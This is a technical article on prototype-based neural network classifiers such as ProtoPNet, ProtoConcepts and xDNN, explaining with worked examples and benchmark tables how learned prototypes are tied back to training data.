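# Prototypes in neural networks: tying learned concepts to training data through density functions and generative models

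## What a prototype is, and what ties it to data

A prototype network is a neural network that classifies inputs by comparing them with typical cases it has learned, called prototypes. Given a photograph of a bird, the network measures how closely parts of the picture resemble a typical woodpecker head, a typical sparrow wing and so on, and adds up these resemblances into a score for each species. To see why the answer was "woodpecker", a user can look at the prototypes that contributed most. An ordinary image classifier has no such cases to inspect, because it computes its answer from millions of weights, few of which mean anything on their own.

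Classifying things by comparing them with representative examples is much older than deep learning, but it has spread quickly since researchers began making the comparison inside neural networks. *Deep Prototype Learning* (Le, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) found 486 studies that use prototypes in medical imaging alone, 401 of them from 2024 or later. A prototype inside a network is a list of numbers with no appearance of its own, so a person can inspect it only if something ties it to data. Researchers have tried several ways of tying prototypes to data, with quite different guarantees.

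### From an image to a class

The first part of the network, the encoder, turns an image into a list of numbers. This list is a point in the latent space, where the network compares inputs with prototypes. Training shapes the encoder, so distances in latent space come to reflect what matters for the task. For example, two photographs of one species against different backgrounds can be close together in latent space even if they differ in almost every pixel. A prototype is a learned point in this space (in some designs, a probability distribution over it) that stands for a typical case and that the network uses in its decision. It may stand for a whole image, as in *Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2017). A prototype that stands for one region of an image, such as a beak, is called a part prototype.

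*Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (Soria, Chihani and colleagues, 2025) gives a toy example in which a network tells emperor penguins from royal penguins. The encoder produces a two-by-two grid of latent points, roughly one for each quarter of the picture. The network has five prototypes and computes a similarity score between every point and every prototype, twenty scores in all. For each prototype it keeps only the highest of the four scores, so a part counts the same wherever it appears in the picture. Each class has a weight for every prototype, and the class's score is the weighted sum of the five scores kept.

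| Prototype | Highest similarity in the image | Weight for emperor | Weight for royal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emperor beak | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| Emperor yellow neck patch | 3 | 10 | 0 |
| Black back, white belly | 1 | 7 | 5 |
| Royal beak | 8 | 0 | 10 |
| Royal yellow crests | 2 | 0 | 15 |

The emperor score is 10×1 + 10×3 + 7×1 = 47. The royal score is 5×1 + 10×8 + 15×2 = 115, so the network outputs "royal penguin", mostly because of the royal beak in the bottom right cell. The names in the left-hand column are for the reader. The network has only the numbers, and training neither uses nor produces the names.

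ProtoPNet, the part-prototype network introduced in *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018), has the same structure on a larger scale, with a seven-by-seven grid and ten prototypes for each of 200 bird species. It converts the squared distance d² between a cell and a prototype into a similarity score, log((d² + 1)/(d² + ε)), where the small constant ε keeps the score finite when the distance is zero. The score is large when the two points nearly coincide, about 0.7 at a distance of 1, and close to zero far away. In one of the paper's examples, a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker scores 6.499 against a prototypical head of its species and 4.392 against a prototypical wing. *An Overview of Prototype Formulations for Interpretable Deep Learning* (Li, Rudolf and colleagues, 2025) compares 14 designs, about half of which use a distance of this kind. Four use cosine similarity,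 which depends only on the angle between the two lists of numbers, and two use the height of a bell curve around the prototype's centre.

An explanation usually shows only the few best-matching prototypes, which can leave out the similarities that decided the class. Soria and colleagues add a second penguin whose similarities to the two emperor prototypes are 6 and 7 instead of 1 and 3, with everything else unchanged. The royal beak is still the best match, at 8, but the emperor score is now 137 against 115, so the network classifies the bird as an emperor penguin. The explanation "because it has a royal beak" fits both birds equally well, so the whole sum is needed to explain why the network puts them in different classes.

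### Averages, neighbours, cluster centres and directions

Li and colleagues (2017) call the word "prototype" overloaded. They use it for a point very close or identical to a training example, but elsewhere it can mean a blend of several examples or a single point that represents an entire class. A small example, which later sections reuse, shows why the difference matters. Suppose the latent space has one dimension, so each encoded training example is a position on a line. Class A has examples at 0, 1, 2, 8 and 9, and class B has examples at 4, 5 and 6.

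```
A   A   A   .   B   B   B   .   A   A
0   1   2   3   4   5   6   7   8   9
```

The average of class A is (0 + 1 + 2 + 8 + 9)/5 = 4. The nearest class A example is two units away, and a class B example is at 4. A network that represented each class by its average would put A at 4 and B at 5, draw the border at 4.5, and misclassify three of the eight training examples (the ones at 4, 8 and 9).

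In few-shot learning, the problem of recognising a new class from a handful of examples, "prototype" nonetheless means an average. Snell, Swersky and Zemel (2017), in *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning*, encode the available examples of each class, take their mean, and assign a new input to the class with the nearest mean. They train the encoder so that each class gathers around a single point, and under that condition the method does well. Given five new classes of photographs and five examples of each, their network was right 68.2% of the time. The figure was 51.1% for the basic version of matching networks, an earlier method that compares the input with the individual examples. A single mean does worse when a class has several clumps. *Infinite Mixture Prototypes for Few-Shot Learning* (2019) reports significantly higher accuracy with several clusters per class when each class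 was an entire alphabet, whose characters look nothing like one another.

At the other extreme, a classifier can store every training example and copy the label of the nearest one. This works for the examples on the line, but it summarises nothing. Bien and Tibshirani (2011), in *Prototype selection for interpretable classification*, look for a short list of real examples, each close to many members of its own class and far from other classes. They draw a ball of fixed radius around each candidate, then choose prototypes to minimise the number of examples left uncovered plus the number covered by a ball of the wrong class, plus a small penalty for each prototype. With a radius of 1.5, balls around the examples at 1 and 8 cover all of class A, a ball around 5 covers all of class B, and none reaches a member of the other class. A ball around the average of class A, at 4, covers no class A example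 and two from class B. On 7,291 images of handwritten digits, their method chose 7s both with and without a serif. It also chose many more 0s than 1s, because people write 0 in more ways.

Cluster centres are closer to what a prototype network learns, but ordinary clustering ignores any later decision, whereas a prototype network usually learns its prototypes together with the classifier that uses them. A cluster centre also doesn't have to be a training example. The k-means algorithm, run on class A with two clusters, returns 1 and 8.5, although no example is at 8.5. *Tree Space Prototypes* (2016) restricts prototypes to the training set because a blend of several images or texts is not a meaningful image or text. The related k-medoids algorithm has the same restriction and would return 1 and either 8 or 9.

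Much research on what neural networks represent describes features of the input as directions in the space of a network's internal activity. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) traces the popular form of this idea to a 2022 proposal by Elhage and colleagues. The further an input lies along a direction, the more it has of the corresponding property. A prototype is a point in the space, and under a distance-based score, inputs are less similar to it the farther away they are. The two ideas are compatible. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes how different cats score high on directions such as furriness and pointed ears, and therefore land in one region of latent space. A cat prototype would be a point in that region.

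The line has only one direction, and no score that steadily rises or falls along it can separate the classes, because class A lies on both sides of class B. Prototypes at 1, 5 and 8 do separate them. Averages fail here for the same reason, since the nearest-mean rule of Snell and colleagues is linear when it uses squared distances. The contrast between prototypes and directions fades under cosine similarity, where only the prototype's own direction counts, but prototypes can still be linked to examples. In *Prototype Language Models*, Ley, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) train prototypes to stay close to the encodings of real text. They contrast these with the directions that sparse dictionary methods learn, which can lie away from any real data and be hard to connect to training evidence.

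### The way back from latent space

The encoder maps images to points in latent space, and classification never needs the reverse. A network can compute its distances and weighted sums even if nobody can visualize its prototypes, so its accuracy doesn't indicate whether they can be visualized. Showing a prototype to a person requires a second map, from latent space back to data. Carmichael, Redgrave and colleagues (2024), in *This Probably Looks Exactly Like That*, call this map the interpretation, and they blame much of the weakness of prototype explanations on the indirect versions in use.

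Suppose training leaves a class A prototype at 3.2, where there is no training example. The nearest example is at 4 and belongs to class B, while the nearest class A example is at 2. Displaying the image at 2 shows the viewer a reasonable example of class A. But the network still measures distances from 3.2, so the class B example at 4 matches the prototype better than the displayed image does.

Moving the prototype onto a real example removes that mismatch, but others remain. Carmichael and colleagues note that an encoder can map quite different images to the same latent point, so the picture alone does not show which of its properties the network registered. Part prototypes add another problem because each grid cell in a deep network draws on a wide, overlapping area of the image, and Le and colleagues warn that a match may depend on pixels outside the displayed patch.

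So an explanation can be no more informative than the map behind its pictures. Le and colleagues write that comparison with prototypes does not, by itself, make a model more interpretable than a linear classifier. Of the 101 medical-imaging studies they analysed in depth, 26 offer explanations that point to an image region or a past case. Only four test whether those explanations are faithful, meaning that they match what the network computed.

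The shortage of tests is awkward because faithfulness is the main advantage claimed for prototype networks. A built-in explanation consists of components that the network uses to compute its output. A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate procedure applied to a finished network, such as highlighting the pixels to which the output is most sensitive. Li and colleagues and Chen and colleagues both prefer built-in explanations because a separate procedure may not match the real computation. In a prototype network, the similarity scores and weights are clearly built in. The pictures are less clearly so, and Carmichael and colleagues note that researchers typically regard the part-level pictures of existing networks as post hoc.

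Several of the ties rely on a model of the data as a whole. A data density is a function that is high where training data are common and low where they are rare. For class A on the line, it has a hump around 1, a smaller hump between 8 and 9, and a trough around 4, where the average is. A generative model is a model of how the data are distributed. Most such models can generate new examples, such as images that resemble the training set without copying any image in it.

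Researchers disagree about whether explanations should include generated images. In *Natural Example-Based Explainability*, Poché, Hervier and Bakkay (2023) argue for using only real training examples. They say that a generative method offers no proof that its images belong with the real data, and that it explains one model with another that itself needs investigating. The argument for generated images is that a real example shows only one case. If the prototype doesn't match any real example, or covers a range of cases, a generated image may be closer to what the network compares inputs with.

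The ties that researchers have proposed are of six kinds, and a single design can combine several of them.

- A penalty during training pulls each prototype towards the encoding of some training example without forcing the two to coincide.
- Replacement sets a learned prototype equal to the encoding of its nearest training example, so that a real image or patch goes with it.
- A peak of the data density places the prototype where training examples are most concentrated.
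- A probability distribution, usually a bell curve with a centre and a spread, takes the place of the single point and records how much the typical case varies.
- A decoder, a network that turns latent points back into images, draws a picture of the prototype.
- An exactly invertible network runs backwards without loss, so a latent point leads back to one definite input.

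## Prototypes held near training examples or replaced by them

The loosest way to tie prototypes to training examples is to add a penalty to the loss that training minimises. Li and colleagues added one to a network with an encoder, a decoder and a small set of whole-image prototypes. For each input, the network computes the squared distance from the encoding to every prototype, multiplies the distances by learned weights and turns the results into class probabilities. Because the network uses distances rather than similarities, a prototype normally has a large negative weight for the class it resembles, so a large distance from a prototype that looks like a 6 makes the class "6" much less likely.

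### Two penalties on distance

The loss has four terms:

loss = E + λR + λ₁R1 + λ₂R2

E is the classification error, which is large when the network gives the correct class a low probability. R is the reconstruction error, the squared difference between each image and the picture the decoder makes from that image's encoding. The other two terms tie the prototypes to the data.

- R1 is the squared distance from a prototype to the nearest encoded training example, averaged over the prototypes.
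- R2 is the squared distance from an encoded training example to the nearest prototype, averaged over the examples.

The constants λ, λ₁ and λ₂ set how much each term matters.

R1 is zero whenever every prototype is on a training example, even if they are all on the same one. R2 is small only when the prototypes cover the data, but a spare prototype far from all the data doesn't increase it. On the line from the previous section, class A is at 0, 1, 2, 8 and 9, and class B is at 4, 5 and 6. Prototypes at 4 and 5 give R1 = 0 and R2 = 6.9, while prototypes at 1, 5 and 8 keep R1 at 0 and reduce R2 to 0.6.

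Neither term accounts for class. Suppose the network treats the prototype at 4 as evidence for class A and the one at 5 as evidence for class B. R1 is still zero because there is a training example at 4, even though that example belongs to class B. As in the previous section, prototypes at these two positions classify only five of the eight examples correctly. The mismatch between the prototype's class and the example's class increases only E.

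In practice, R1 is also noisier than its definition suggests. Searching the whole training set at every step would take too long, so Li and colleagues search only the current random batch, which held 250 images in their study of handwritten digits. The nearest image can change from one batch to the next, so successive steps may pull a prototype towards different images.

That study used MNIST, a standard collection of digit images. The encoder compressed each image from 784 pixels to 40 numbers, and the network had 15 prototypes for the ten digits. It classified 99.22% of the test images correctly. Two comparison networks, one without the prototype layer and one that also lacked the decoder, reached 99.24% and 99.23%.

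Most of the 15 decoded prototypes looked like real handwriting, and three were 6s with different loops and slants. For one test image of a 6, the network computed distances of 0.15, 0.29 and 0.41 to those three, and at least 0.70 to every other prototype. One prototype looked like a 2, but its most negative weights were for 7 (−4.82) and 8 (−4.14), not 2 (−2.69), so a viewer who saw only the picture would misjudge what it does.

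Li and colleagues tested what R1 and R2 contribute on a different dataset, 1,859 training images of computer-rendered cars seen from 11 angles, where the task was to name the angle. With both terms, the 11 decoded prototypes looked like cars. Without R1, they did not look like real images, whether or not R2 was present. With R1 but without R2, some prototypes were similar to each other and the set did not fully cover the data. The comparison relies on visual inspection and one small dataset, but the results fit the definitions of R1 and R2.

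Even with both terms, every decoded car had the same average colour. Li and colleagues plausibly interpret this as a sign that colour doesn't matter for recognising the angle, but it also means that a decoded car need not match any car in the training set. Narayanan and Bergen (2024), in *Prototype-Based Methods in Explainable AI and Emerging Opportunities in the Geosciences*, note that this kind of decoding isn't guaranteed to produce a realistic image. Chen and colleagues report that the decoder fails on natural photographs, and their own network, ProtoPNet, doesn't use one.

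### Part prototypes in ProtoPNet

ProtoPNet takes the pictures of its prototypes from the training images. The scores of one prototype against all 49 grid cells form a similarity map, which the network can enlarge to the size of the photograph and display as a heat map. In one example, a photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow scores 3.954 against a head prototype of its own species and 1.447 against a head prototype of Brewer's sparrow.

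Training has three stages, which can repeat. The first stage adjusts the encoder and the prototypes together. Each prototype belongs to one class from the start, with a fixed weight of 1 for that class and −0.5 for every other class. The loss adds two terms to the classification error.

- The cluster cost looks at each training image and takes the smallest squared distance between any of its patches (the encodings in its grid cells) and any prototype of its own class. It is the average of these distances.
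- The separation cost is the same average for prototypes of the other classes, with a minus sign. Minimising it pushes patches away from prototypes of the wrong class.

The cluster cost is essentially R2 with patches and class labels added. ProtoPNet has no counterpart to R1, so if a prototype is never the closest of its class's ten to any training image, the cluster cost does not pull on it. A prototype that is the closest for many images is pulled towards all their patches at once, and so towards their average. On the line, with the encodings held fixed and a single class A prototype, the cluster cost is lowest at the class average, 4. The separation cost pushes the prototype away from the class B example, but not onto a class A example.

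Stage two replaces the prototypes with training examples. Stage three adjusts only the final weights, with a penalty that shrinks the weights of −0.5 towards zero. Chen and colleagues want few negative weights because a lack of resemblance to a sparrow is a poor reason to classify a bird as a woodpecker.

### Replacement and its theorem

The replacement step sets each prototype equal to the nearest patch from any training image of the same class. To show the prototype as part of an image, ProtoPNet runs the image containing that patch through the network, enlarges the similarity map, and draws a box around the region with the top 5% of scores. Later tests cast doubt on whether the boxed pixels are the ones that matter.

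*This looks like what?* (2025), a survey of prototype-based models, gives three reasons for calling ProtoPNet inherently interpretable: its final layer is a simple linear model, its decision depends only on the prototypes, and the prototypes reflect meaningful parts of the data. The first two follow from the architecture, while the third depends on replacing the prototypes with training examples.

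On the line, the class A prototype at 4 moves to 2, the nearest class A example. The class B prototype stays at 5, so the border shifts from 4.5 to 3.5. The class B example at 4 is now classified correctly, which brings the total to six of eight examples, up from five. The class A examples at 8 and 9 are still wrong because one prototype can't cover both clumps. The search must be limited to class A examples here, because a search over all examples would have left the prototype at 4 and shown the viewer a class B example as a typical case of class A.

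Replacement improved accuracy in this example, but moving a prototype can also reduce it. Chen and colleagues prove a theorem about when replacement leaves a prediction unchanged. The theorem applies to an image that the network classifies correctly before replacement, with m prototypes for every class. It assumes that some number δ between 0 and 1 satisfies the following conditions.

- For every prototype, the closest patch in the image is the same before and after replacement.
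- Each class's score is the plain sum of the similarities to its own prototypes, so the weights are 1 for the prototype's own class and 0 for all others.
- Every prototype of the correct class starts within √(1 − δ) of its closest patch in the image, and moves by at most √(1 + δ) − 1 times its distance from that patch.
- Every prototype of another class moves by at most θ times its distance from its closest patch, less √ε. Here θ is the smaller of √(1 + δ) − 1 and 1 − 1/√(2 − δ), and ε is the small constant in the similarity formula.

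Then the correct class's score falls by at most Δ = m log((1 + δ)(2 − δ)), and no other class's score rises by more than Δ. If the correct class led by at least 2Δ, it still wins. Intuitively, a similarity score can't change much when the prototype moves a short way compared with its distance from the patch.

The conditions are strict. For any permitted δ, (1 + δ)(2 − δ) lies between 2 and 2.25, so with ten prototypes per class the required lead is between 13.9 and 16.2 points, however little the prototypes move. By comparison, the woodpecker's head and wing similarities in the previous section add up to 10.9. The two limits on prototypes of the correct class together rule out any move longer than about 0.17. At the first replacement, the weights for other classes are also still −0.5, not 0.

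The theorem makes it plausible that moving a prototype a small distance is harmless, but it doesn't show that the distances are small. Chen and colleagues rely on the cluster cost to keep the distances small, but the cluster cost does not pull each prototype onto a patch.

They tested the full procedure on CUB-200-2011, a collection of nearly 12,000 photographs of 200 bird species, using images cropped to the bird. With six different encoders, ProtoPNet's accuracy ranged from 76.1% to 80.2%. It was more accurate than the same encoder without prototypes in two cases, by 1.5 and 2.9 points, and less accurate in the other four, by 0.3 to 3.5 points. Adding the scores of three ProtoPNets raised accuracy to 84.8% but tripled the number of prototypes to inspect.

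Later work suggests that the design can perform better than these figures indicate. In *This Looks Better than That*, Willard, Mokel and colleagues (2024) reimplemented ProtoPNet with cosine similarity instead of its distance-based similarity, and searched systematically for good training settings. Their version achieved the best accuracy then reported for a part-prototype network on this dataset. They suspect that some gains credited to newer designs came from cosine similarity and better tuning.

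These comparisons are all between ProtoPNet and either networks without prototypes or other prototype networks, so they don't measure how much the replacement step itself reduces accuracy.

### What replacement costs

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Mixture of Gaussian-distributed Prototypes with Generative Modelling*, tracked accuracy on the birds throughout training for ProtoPNet and TesNet, a variant that makes the prototypes of a class nearly perpendicular to one another. Accuracy drops sharply in both models each time training examples replace the prototypes. Retraining the final weights and repeating the cycle recovers some of the loss, but they report that accuracy ends well below its level before replacement.

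Wang and colleagues attribute the drops to how far replacement moves the prototypes. In two-dimensional plots of the latent space for five randomly chosen species, the prototypes lie well away from the nearest training patches. These plots are weak evidence on their own, because the method used to make them, t-SNE, distorts distances. To address the problem, Wang and colleagues learn each prototype as the centre of a bell curve fitted to many patches.

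Peng, He and Chen (2025) measured the distances directly in *ProtoSolo*. They trained ProtoPNet and their own network, ProtoSolo, which uses only the best-matching prototype of each class, and compared accuracy with and without replacement. *Neural Prototype Trees for Interpretable Fine-grained Image Recognition* (2020) reports the same kind of measurement for ProtoTree, which arranges prototypes in a decision tree. The table below combines their results. "Cars" is Stanford Cars, a set of photographs of 196 car models.

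| Network and data | Distance to nearest training patch | Accuracy without replacement | Accuracy with replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoTree, birds | 0.002 | 82.19% | 82.20% |
| ProtoTree, cars | 0.0005 | 86.58% | 86.58% |
| ProtoSolo, birds | 0.01 | 74.9% | 74.8% |
| ProtoSolo, cars | 0.01 | 89.5% | 89.1% |
| ProtoPNet, birds | 1.36 | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| ProtoPNet, cars | 1.16 | 89.9% | 86.1% |

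The three networks have different latent spaces, so their distances are only roughly comparable, but the gap between 0.01 and 1.36 is too wide for that to matter much. ProtoPNet's prototypes are also far outside the theorem's limit of 0.17.

The ProtoPNet accuracies with and without replacement may not come from matched runs. Peng and colleagues describe using a ResNet50 encoder, but their figures with replacement, 79.2% and 86.1%, are the same as those published years earlier for ProtoPNet with a ResNet34 encoder. The loss of 3.8 points on cars could partly reflect the difference in encoders. On birds the final loss is only 0.6 points, much smaller than the sudden drops in the curves of Wang and colleagues would suggest.

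ProtoTree shows that prototypes can be replaced by training patches with almost no effect on the model. At each branch of the tree, the probability of going right is exp(−d), where d is the distance from the prototype to the closest patch in the image. To send an image right with near certainty, that distance has to be almost zero. Training therefore brings prototypes very close to real patches before the single replacement at the end. ProtoPNet's training doesn't push prototypes this close, because a prototype can help to separate the classes from a distance.

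Replacing prototypes more often would not solve the problem. *ProtoEEGNet* (2023), which applies the design to recordings of brain activity, notes that the original ProtoPNet replaced its prototypes only at epochs 10, 20 and 30 (an epoch is one pass through the training data) and let them move freely in between. But the encoder keeps changing too, so even a prototype that stayed put would soon stop matching the patch it came from, which Willard and colleagues describe as prototypes decoupling from their source images. Only a replacement after the encoder's last update gives a lasting match. Each replacement also requires searching the training images, which Wang and colleagues expect to be a burden for datasets with millions of images.

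The drops in accuracy also make it harder to decide when to stop training. A common rule is to stop once accuracy no longer improves, but replacement can lower accuracy more early in training than later. Willard and colleagues therefore record accuracy just before and after each replacement, and stop only when neither has exceeded its previous best for three replacements in a row.

Some designs omit the replacement step. Wang and colleagues object that the prototypes in these designs do not correspond to real patches. Peng and colleagues reply that the prototypes are close enough without replacement, and that the nearest patch can still be displayed. They cite a cosine similarity of 0.93 between ProtoPNet's bird prototypes and their nearest patches.

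The argument works for ProtoSolo, where the displayed patch is at a distance of 0.01 from the prototype, but it is much weaker for ProtoPNet, where the distance is 1.36. By ProtoPNet's similarity formula, with the value of ε that Peng and colleagues use, a patch at that distance scores about 0.43, while a patch that coincides with the prototype scores about 9.2. The displayed patch would therefore be a poor match for the prototype it was supposed to illustrate.

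Most designs still replace prototypes with training examples. *Sanity checks and improvements for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification* (2023) accepts a possible loss of accuracy to anchor prototypes to real images. *Prototype-based Explainable Neural Networks with Channel-specific Reasoning for Geospatial Learning Tasks* (2026) replaces prototypes every few training cycles and lets the user choose the exact frequency.

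### What a real patch leaves open

Replacement guarantees that a prototype is the encoding of some patch from the right class, but the patch may still be a bad one. Chen and colleagues found prototypes that matched background instead of birds. The training patches nearest to such a prototype usually come from several species, so it can be detected and removed automatically. If one remains, the user can at least see it. One ProtoTree, for example, recognised grey catbirds partly by the presence of a leaf, and the displayed patch made that bias obvious.

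Replacement also does not keep a class's prototypes distinct. On the line, class A prototypes at 2.4 and 2.9 would both move to 2. In *This Looks Distinctly Like That*, Jia, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that ordinary training encourages such duplication. Late in training, the encodings of a class contract towards their average, and the prototypes follow them. Penalties for similarity between prototypes are often too weak to prevent this.

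Jia and colleagues' network instead forces the prototypes of a class to be exactly perpendicular, which makes them more varied. It reached 88.4% accuracy on birds, compared with 85.2% without the constraint. Replacing these prototypes with real patches would generally break the right angles. Jia and colleagues only look up the training patch that best matches each prototype, so the prototypes are not exactly equal to training patches.

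The remaining difficulty is that one patch has many properties. If a prototype shows a red throat, the network might be matching the colour, the shape of the throat, the texture of the feathers or the contrast with the breast. *This Looks Like Those* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) addresses this with ProtoConcepts, a modification that works with several prototype networks. Each prototype becomes a ball in latent space with a learned centre and radius. The explanation can then show every training patch inside the ball, so the viewer can look for what they have in common.

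In one example, ProtoPNet classifies a male ruby-throated hummingbird using a prototype that shows a red throat. The patches in the corresponding ball suggest that the prototype represents a broader concept, a grey head and the transition to the body, with red or grey on the throat and white on the breast. A viewer who saw only the prototype's patch would probably have concluded that the red was decisive.

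The patches shown for a prototype represent the computation accurately only if all patches in the ball are interchangeable. ProtoConcepts ensures this by capping the similarity score, so that every patch inside the ball gets the same maximum score. Outside the ball, the score depends on the distance to the centre, as in ProtoPNet. The cap also prevents the network from treating a patch near the centre as more typical than one near the edge.

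On the line, a ball of radius 0.5 around 8.5 contains the class A examples at 8 and 9, so a prototype can stay at 8.5 even though there is no example there. Replacing it with a training example would move it. But a ball doesn't correct a badly placed prototype. As with the balls of Bien and Tibshirani, a growing ball centred at 4 reaches class B examples before any from class A.

Training therefore has to get training patches inside each ball without letting the balls grow too large. ProtoConcepts changes the cluster cost so that each training image pulls several prototypes of its class closer, not just the nearest one. In the ProtoPNet version, each image pulls all ten prototypes of its class. A second penalty, the sum of the squared radii, keeps the balls small. There is no replacement step. After training, ProtoConcepts discards any ball that contains no training patch and readjusts the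 final weights.

On birds, the ProtoPNet version was about as accurate as ProtoPNet, scoring 77.9%, 80.7% and 78.0% with three encoders, against ProtoPNet's 78.0%, 80.1% and 78.0%. It kept at least 1,970 of its 2,000 prototypes on average. Ma and colleagues found that the outcome depends heavily on the initial radius when they tested a version of ProtoPool, a network whose classes share 202 prototypes.

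| Starting radius | Accuracy before discarding empty balls | Prototypes kept, of 202 | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | 85.4% | 61 | 81.5% |
| 4.5 | 85.2% | 188 | 85.2% |
| 5.0 | 85.2% | 202 | 85.0% |

With the smallest radius, about 70% of the balls contained no training patch, yet accuracy before these balls were removed was as high as in the other two rows. As before, high accuracy did not mean that most prototypes had matching training patches. If the radius is too large, a ball may contain patches that have little in common.

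Ma and colleagues also tested whether the extra patches help people. For each of ten test images, they showed participants the explanations for the network's two highest-scoring classes, without the scores. About 50 online participants per method had to work out which class the network had chosen. They were right 62.1% of the time with ProtoConcepts and 51.5% of the time with ProtoPNet, a rate statistically indistinguishable from guessing.

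The test used only ten images, and 62% is a modest score on a question with two possible answers. The study also didn't ask participants to name the property that the patches shared, although several patches were shown to make that property clear. ProtoConcepts leaves the naming to the viewer, and Ma and colleagues acknowledge that in fields such as mammography the shared property may not have a name.

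## Prototypes chosen at peaks of the data density

ProtoPNet first learns its prototypes and then moves them onto training examples. xDNN, the classifier in *Towards Explainable Deep Neural Networks (xDNN)* (Angelov and Soares, 2019), encodes the training images with an existing network and picks its prototypes from them instead of learning them. The stated criterion is that each prototype is a local peak of the data density.

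The encoder is VGG-16, an older image classifier already trained on general photographs. It turns each image into 4,096 numbers, which xDNN rescales to lie between 0 and 1. All later steps run separately for each class.

### A density centred on one mean

xDNN computes the density at an encoded image x as

D(x) = 1 / (1 + ‖x − μ‖²/σ²)

where μ is the mean of the class's encoded images and σ² is their variance, the average squared distance from the mean. The formula needs no optimisation, because μ and σ² come straight from the data. D is 1 at the mean, 0.5 where the squared distance equals the variance, and close to zero far away.

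On the line from the earlier sections, class A (0, 1, 2, 8 and 9) has a mean of 4 and a variance of (16 + 9 + 4 + 16 + 25)/5 = 14.

| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 (no class A example) | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.36 |

D's only peak is at the mean. Among the class A examples, D is highest at 2, on the edge of the larger clump. D therefore measures closeness to the class average, not how many examples are nearby. A Gaussian mixture with two bell curves would have a peak over each clump.

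Angelov and Soares also define a quantity called typicality, which can have several peaks:

τ(x) = Σ Nᵢ Dᵢ(x) / Σ Nᵢ ∫ Dᵢ(x) dx

The sums run over "data clouds", the groups of images attached to each prototype, and Nᵢ is the number of images in cloud i. The published formula has no subscript on D, but τ can have several peaks only if each cloud uses its own mean and variance. With the clouds {0, 1, 2} and {8, 9}, τ is about 0.28 at 1, 0.19 at 8.5 and 0.02 at 4, which matches the shape of the data much better.

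Typicality can't explain where the clouds come from, though, since they must exist before τ has more than one peak. Another problem is that D falls off so slowly that its integral over the whole space is infinite in two or more dimensions, and xDNN's space has 4,096 dimensions.

### How an image becomes a prototype

xDNN reads the images of a class one at a time, and the first becomes a prototype. For each later image, xDNN updates the mean and variance, recomputes the density of the image and of every existing prototype, and applies a two-part rule.

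- If the image's density is at least as high as that of every prototype, or at least as low as that of every prototype, the image becomes a new prototype with its own cloud.
- Otherwise it joins the cloud of the nearest prototype, and the prototype's position shifts towards it. (The printed formula for the shift appears to contain a misprint; the example below uses the average of the cloud's members.)

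Since D depends only on distance from the mean, an image becomes a prototype if it is closer to the mean than all existing prototypes or farther away than all of them. This rule is how a formula with one peak produces several prototypes. But the second condition selects images where the density is unusually low, not where it peaks.

The outcome also depends on the order of the images. If class A arrives in the order 0, 1, 2, 8, 9, all five examples become prototypes. In the order 2, 9, 1, 0, 8, only the examples at 2 and 9 do. The examples at 1 and 0 then join the cloud of the prototype at 2, and the example at 8 joins the cloud of the prototype at 9. The prototypes end up at 1 and 8.5, the positions k-means finds, but the stored images are still those at 2 and 9. The stored images are actual training images, as Angelov and Soares describe their prototypes, but a prototype's position can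 move away from its image as its cloud grows.

*Explainable prototype-based image classification using adaptive feature extractors in medical images* (Vasconcellos, Tavora and colleagues, 2025) describes an offline version of the method that does not depend on the order of the data. This version divides each image's D by the sum of D over the class, which avoids the infinite integral. Starting from the image with the highest value, it repeatedly moves to the nearest unvisited image. An image that has a higher value than both its neighbours in this chain counts as a local peak. A later step removes small clusters that overlap with larger ones.

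For class A, the chain is 2, 1, 0, 8, 9. If μ is the class mean, the densities never rise along the chain, so the only peak is the starting point. If the example at 8 were at 7.5, it would be closer to the mean than the example at 0 and would count as a second peak. Even then, the peak would be on the side of its clump that faces the class mean, not in the middle.

xDNN can then write each class as a rule: IF the image resembles prototype 1 OR prototype 2 OR ... THEN the class is "daylight scene". Resemblance has the same form as D, with the prototype in place of the mean, and OR means taking the highest value. xDNN therefore assigns the image the class of its single most similar prototype, unlike in the penguin example, where the whole weighted sum mattered. To shorten the rules, xDNN merges neighbouring clouds of the same class into larger regions called MegaClouds.

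### Early results

The journal version, Angelov and Soares (2020), reports results on four datasets.

| Dataset | xDNN | Strongest neural network in the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| iRoads, 4,656 road scenes in seven conditions | 99.59% | 99.51% |
| Caltech-256, 30,607 images in 257 categories | 75.41% | 75.14% |
| Caltech-101, 102 categories | 94.31% | 91.44% |
| COVID-CT, lung scans with and without COVID-19 | 88.6% | 84.7% |

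On iRoads, xDNN took 4.32 seconds to train on an ordinary personal computer, compared with 836 seconds for VGG-16. The xDNN time excludes the earlier training of the encoder.

These results showed that a simple classifier on top of a good encoder could compete with the full networks of the time. The 2019 version reported the Caltech-256 figure as a world record, but the margin was 0.27 points, and the comparison excluded networks trained with altered copies of the images. On the lung scans, xDNN found more of the infected patients than the baseline network (88.6% against 76.2%), but a larger share of its positive diagnoses were wrong (10.3% against 3.0%).

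Angelov and Soares also compare xDNN's 27 components on iRoads with 521 prototypes in their earlier method. The 27 are MegaClouds, each of which can contain many prototypes, so the two counts aren't comparable. Angelov and Soares also did not test randomly drawn prototypes, so it was unclear how much the density rule contributed.

### IDEAL: a fixed encoder and a free choice of prototypes

*IDEAL* (Angelov, Kangin and Zhang, 2025) made that comparison, treating the encoder and the choice of prototypes as separate parts. The encoder comes from a foundation model, a large network trained on broad data for reuse in many tasks, and stays frozen. Any selection method can then supply the prototypes, and a new image gets the class of the nearest prototype.

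The table shows accuracy with a vision transformer, a more recent kind of image network, as the encoder. The last column shows the accuracy of the same network without prototypes, after fine-tuning (further training on the task itself). CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain small photographs in 10 and 100 classes, and EuroSAT contains satellite images.

| Dataset | Random images | xDNN's rule | k-means centres | Fine-tuned, no prototypes |
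|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.23% | 93.59% | 95.59% | 98.51% |
| CIFAR-100 | 72.39% | 76.24% | 79.12% | 90.29% |
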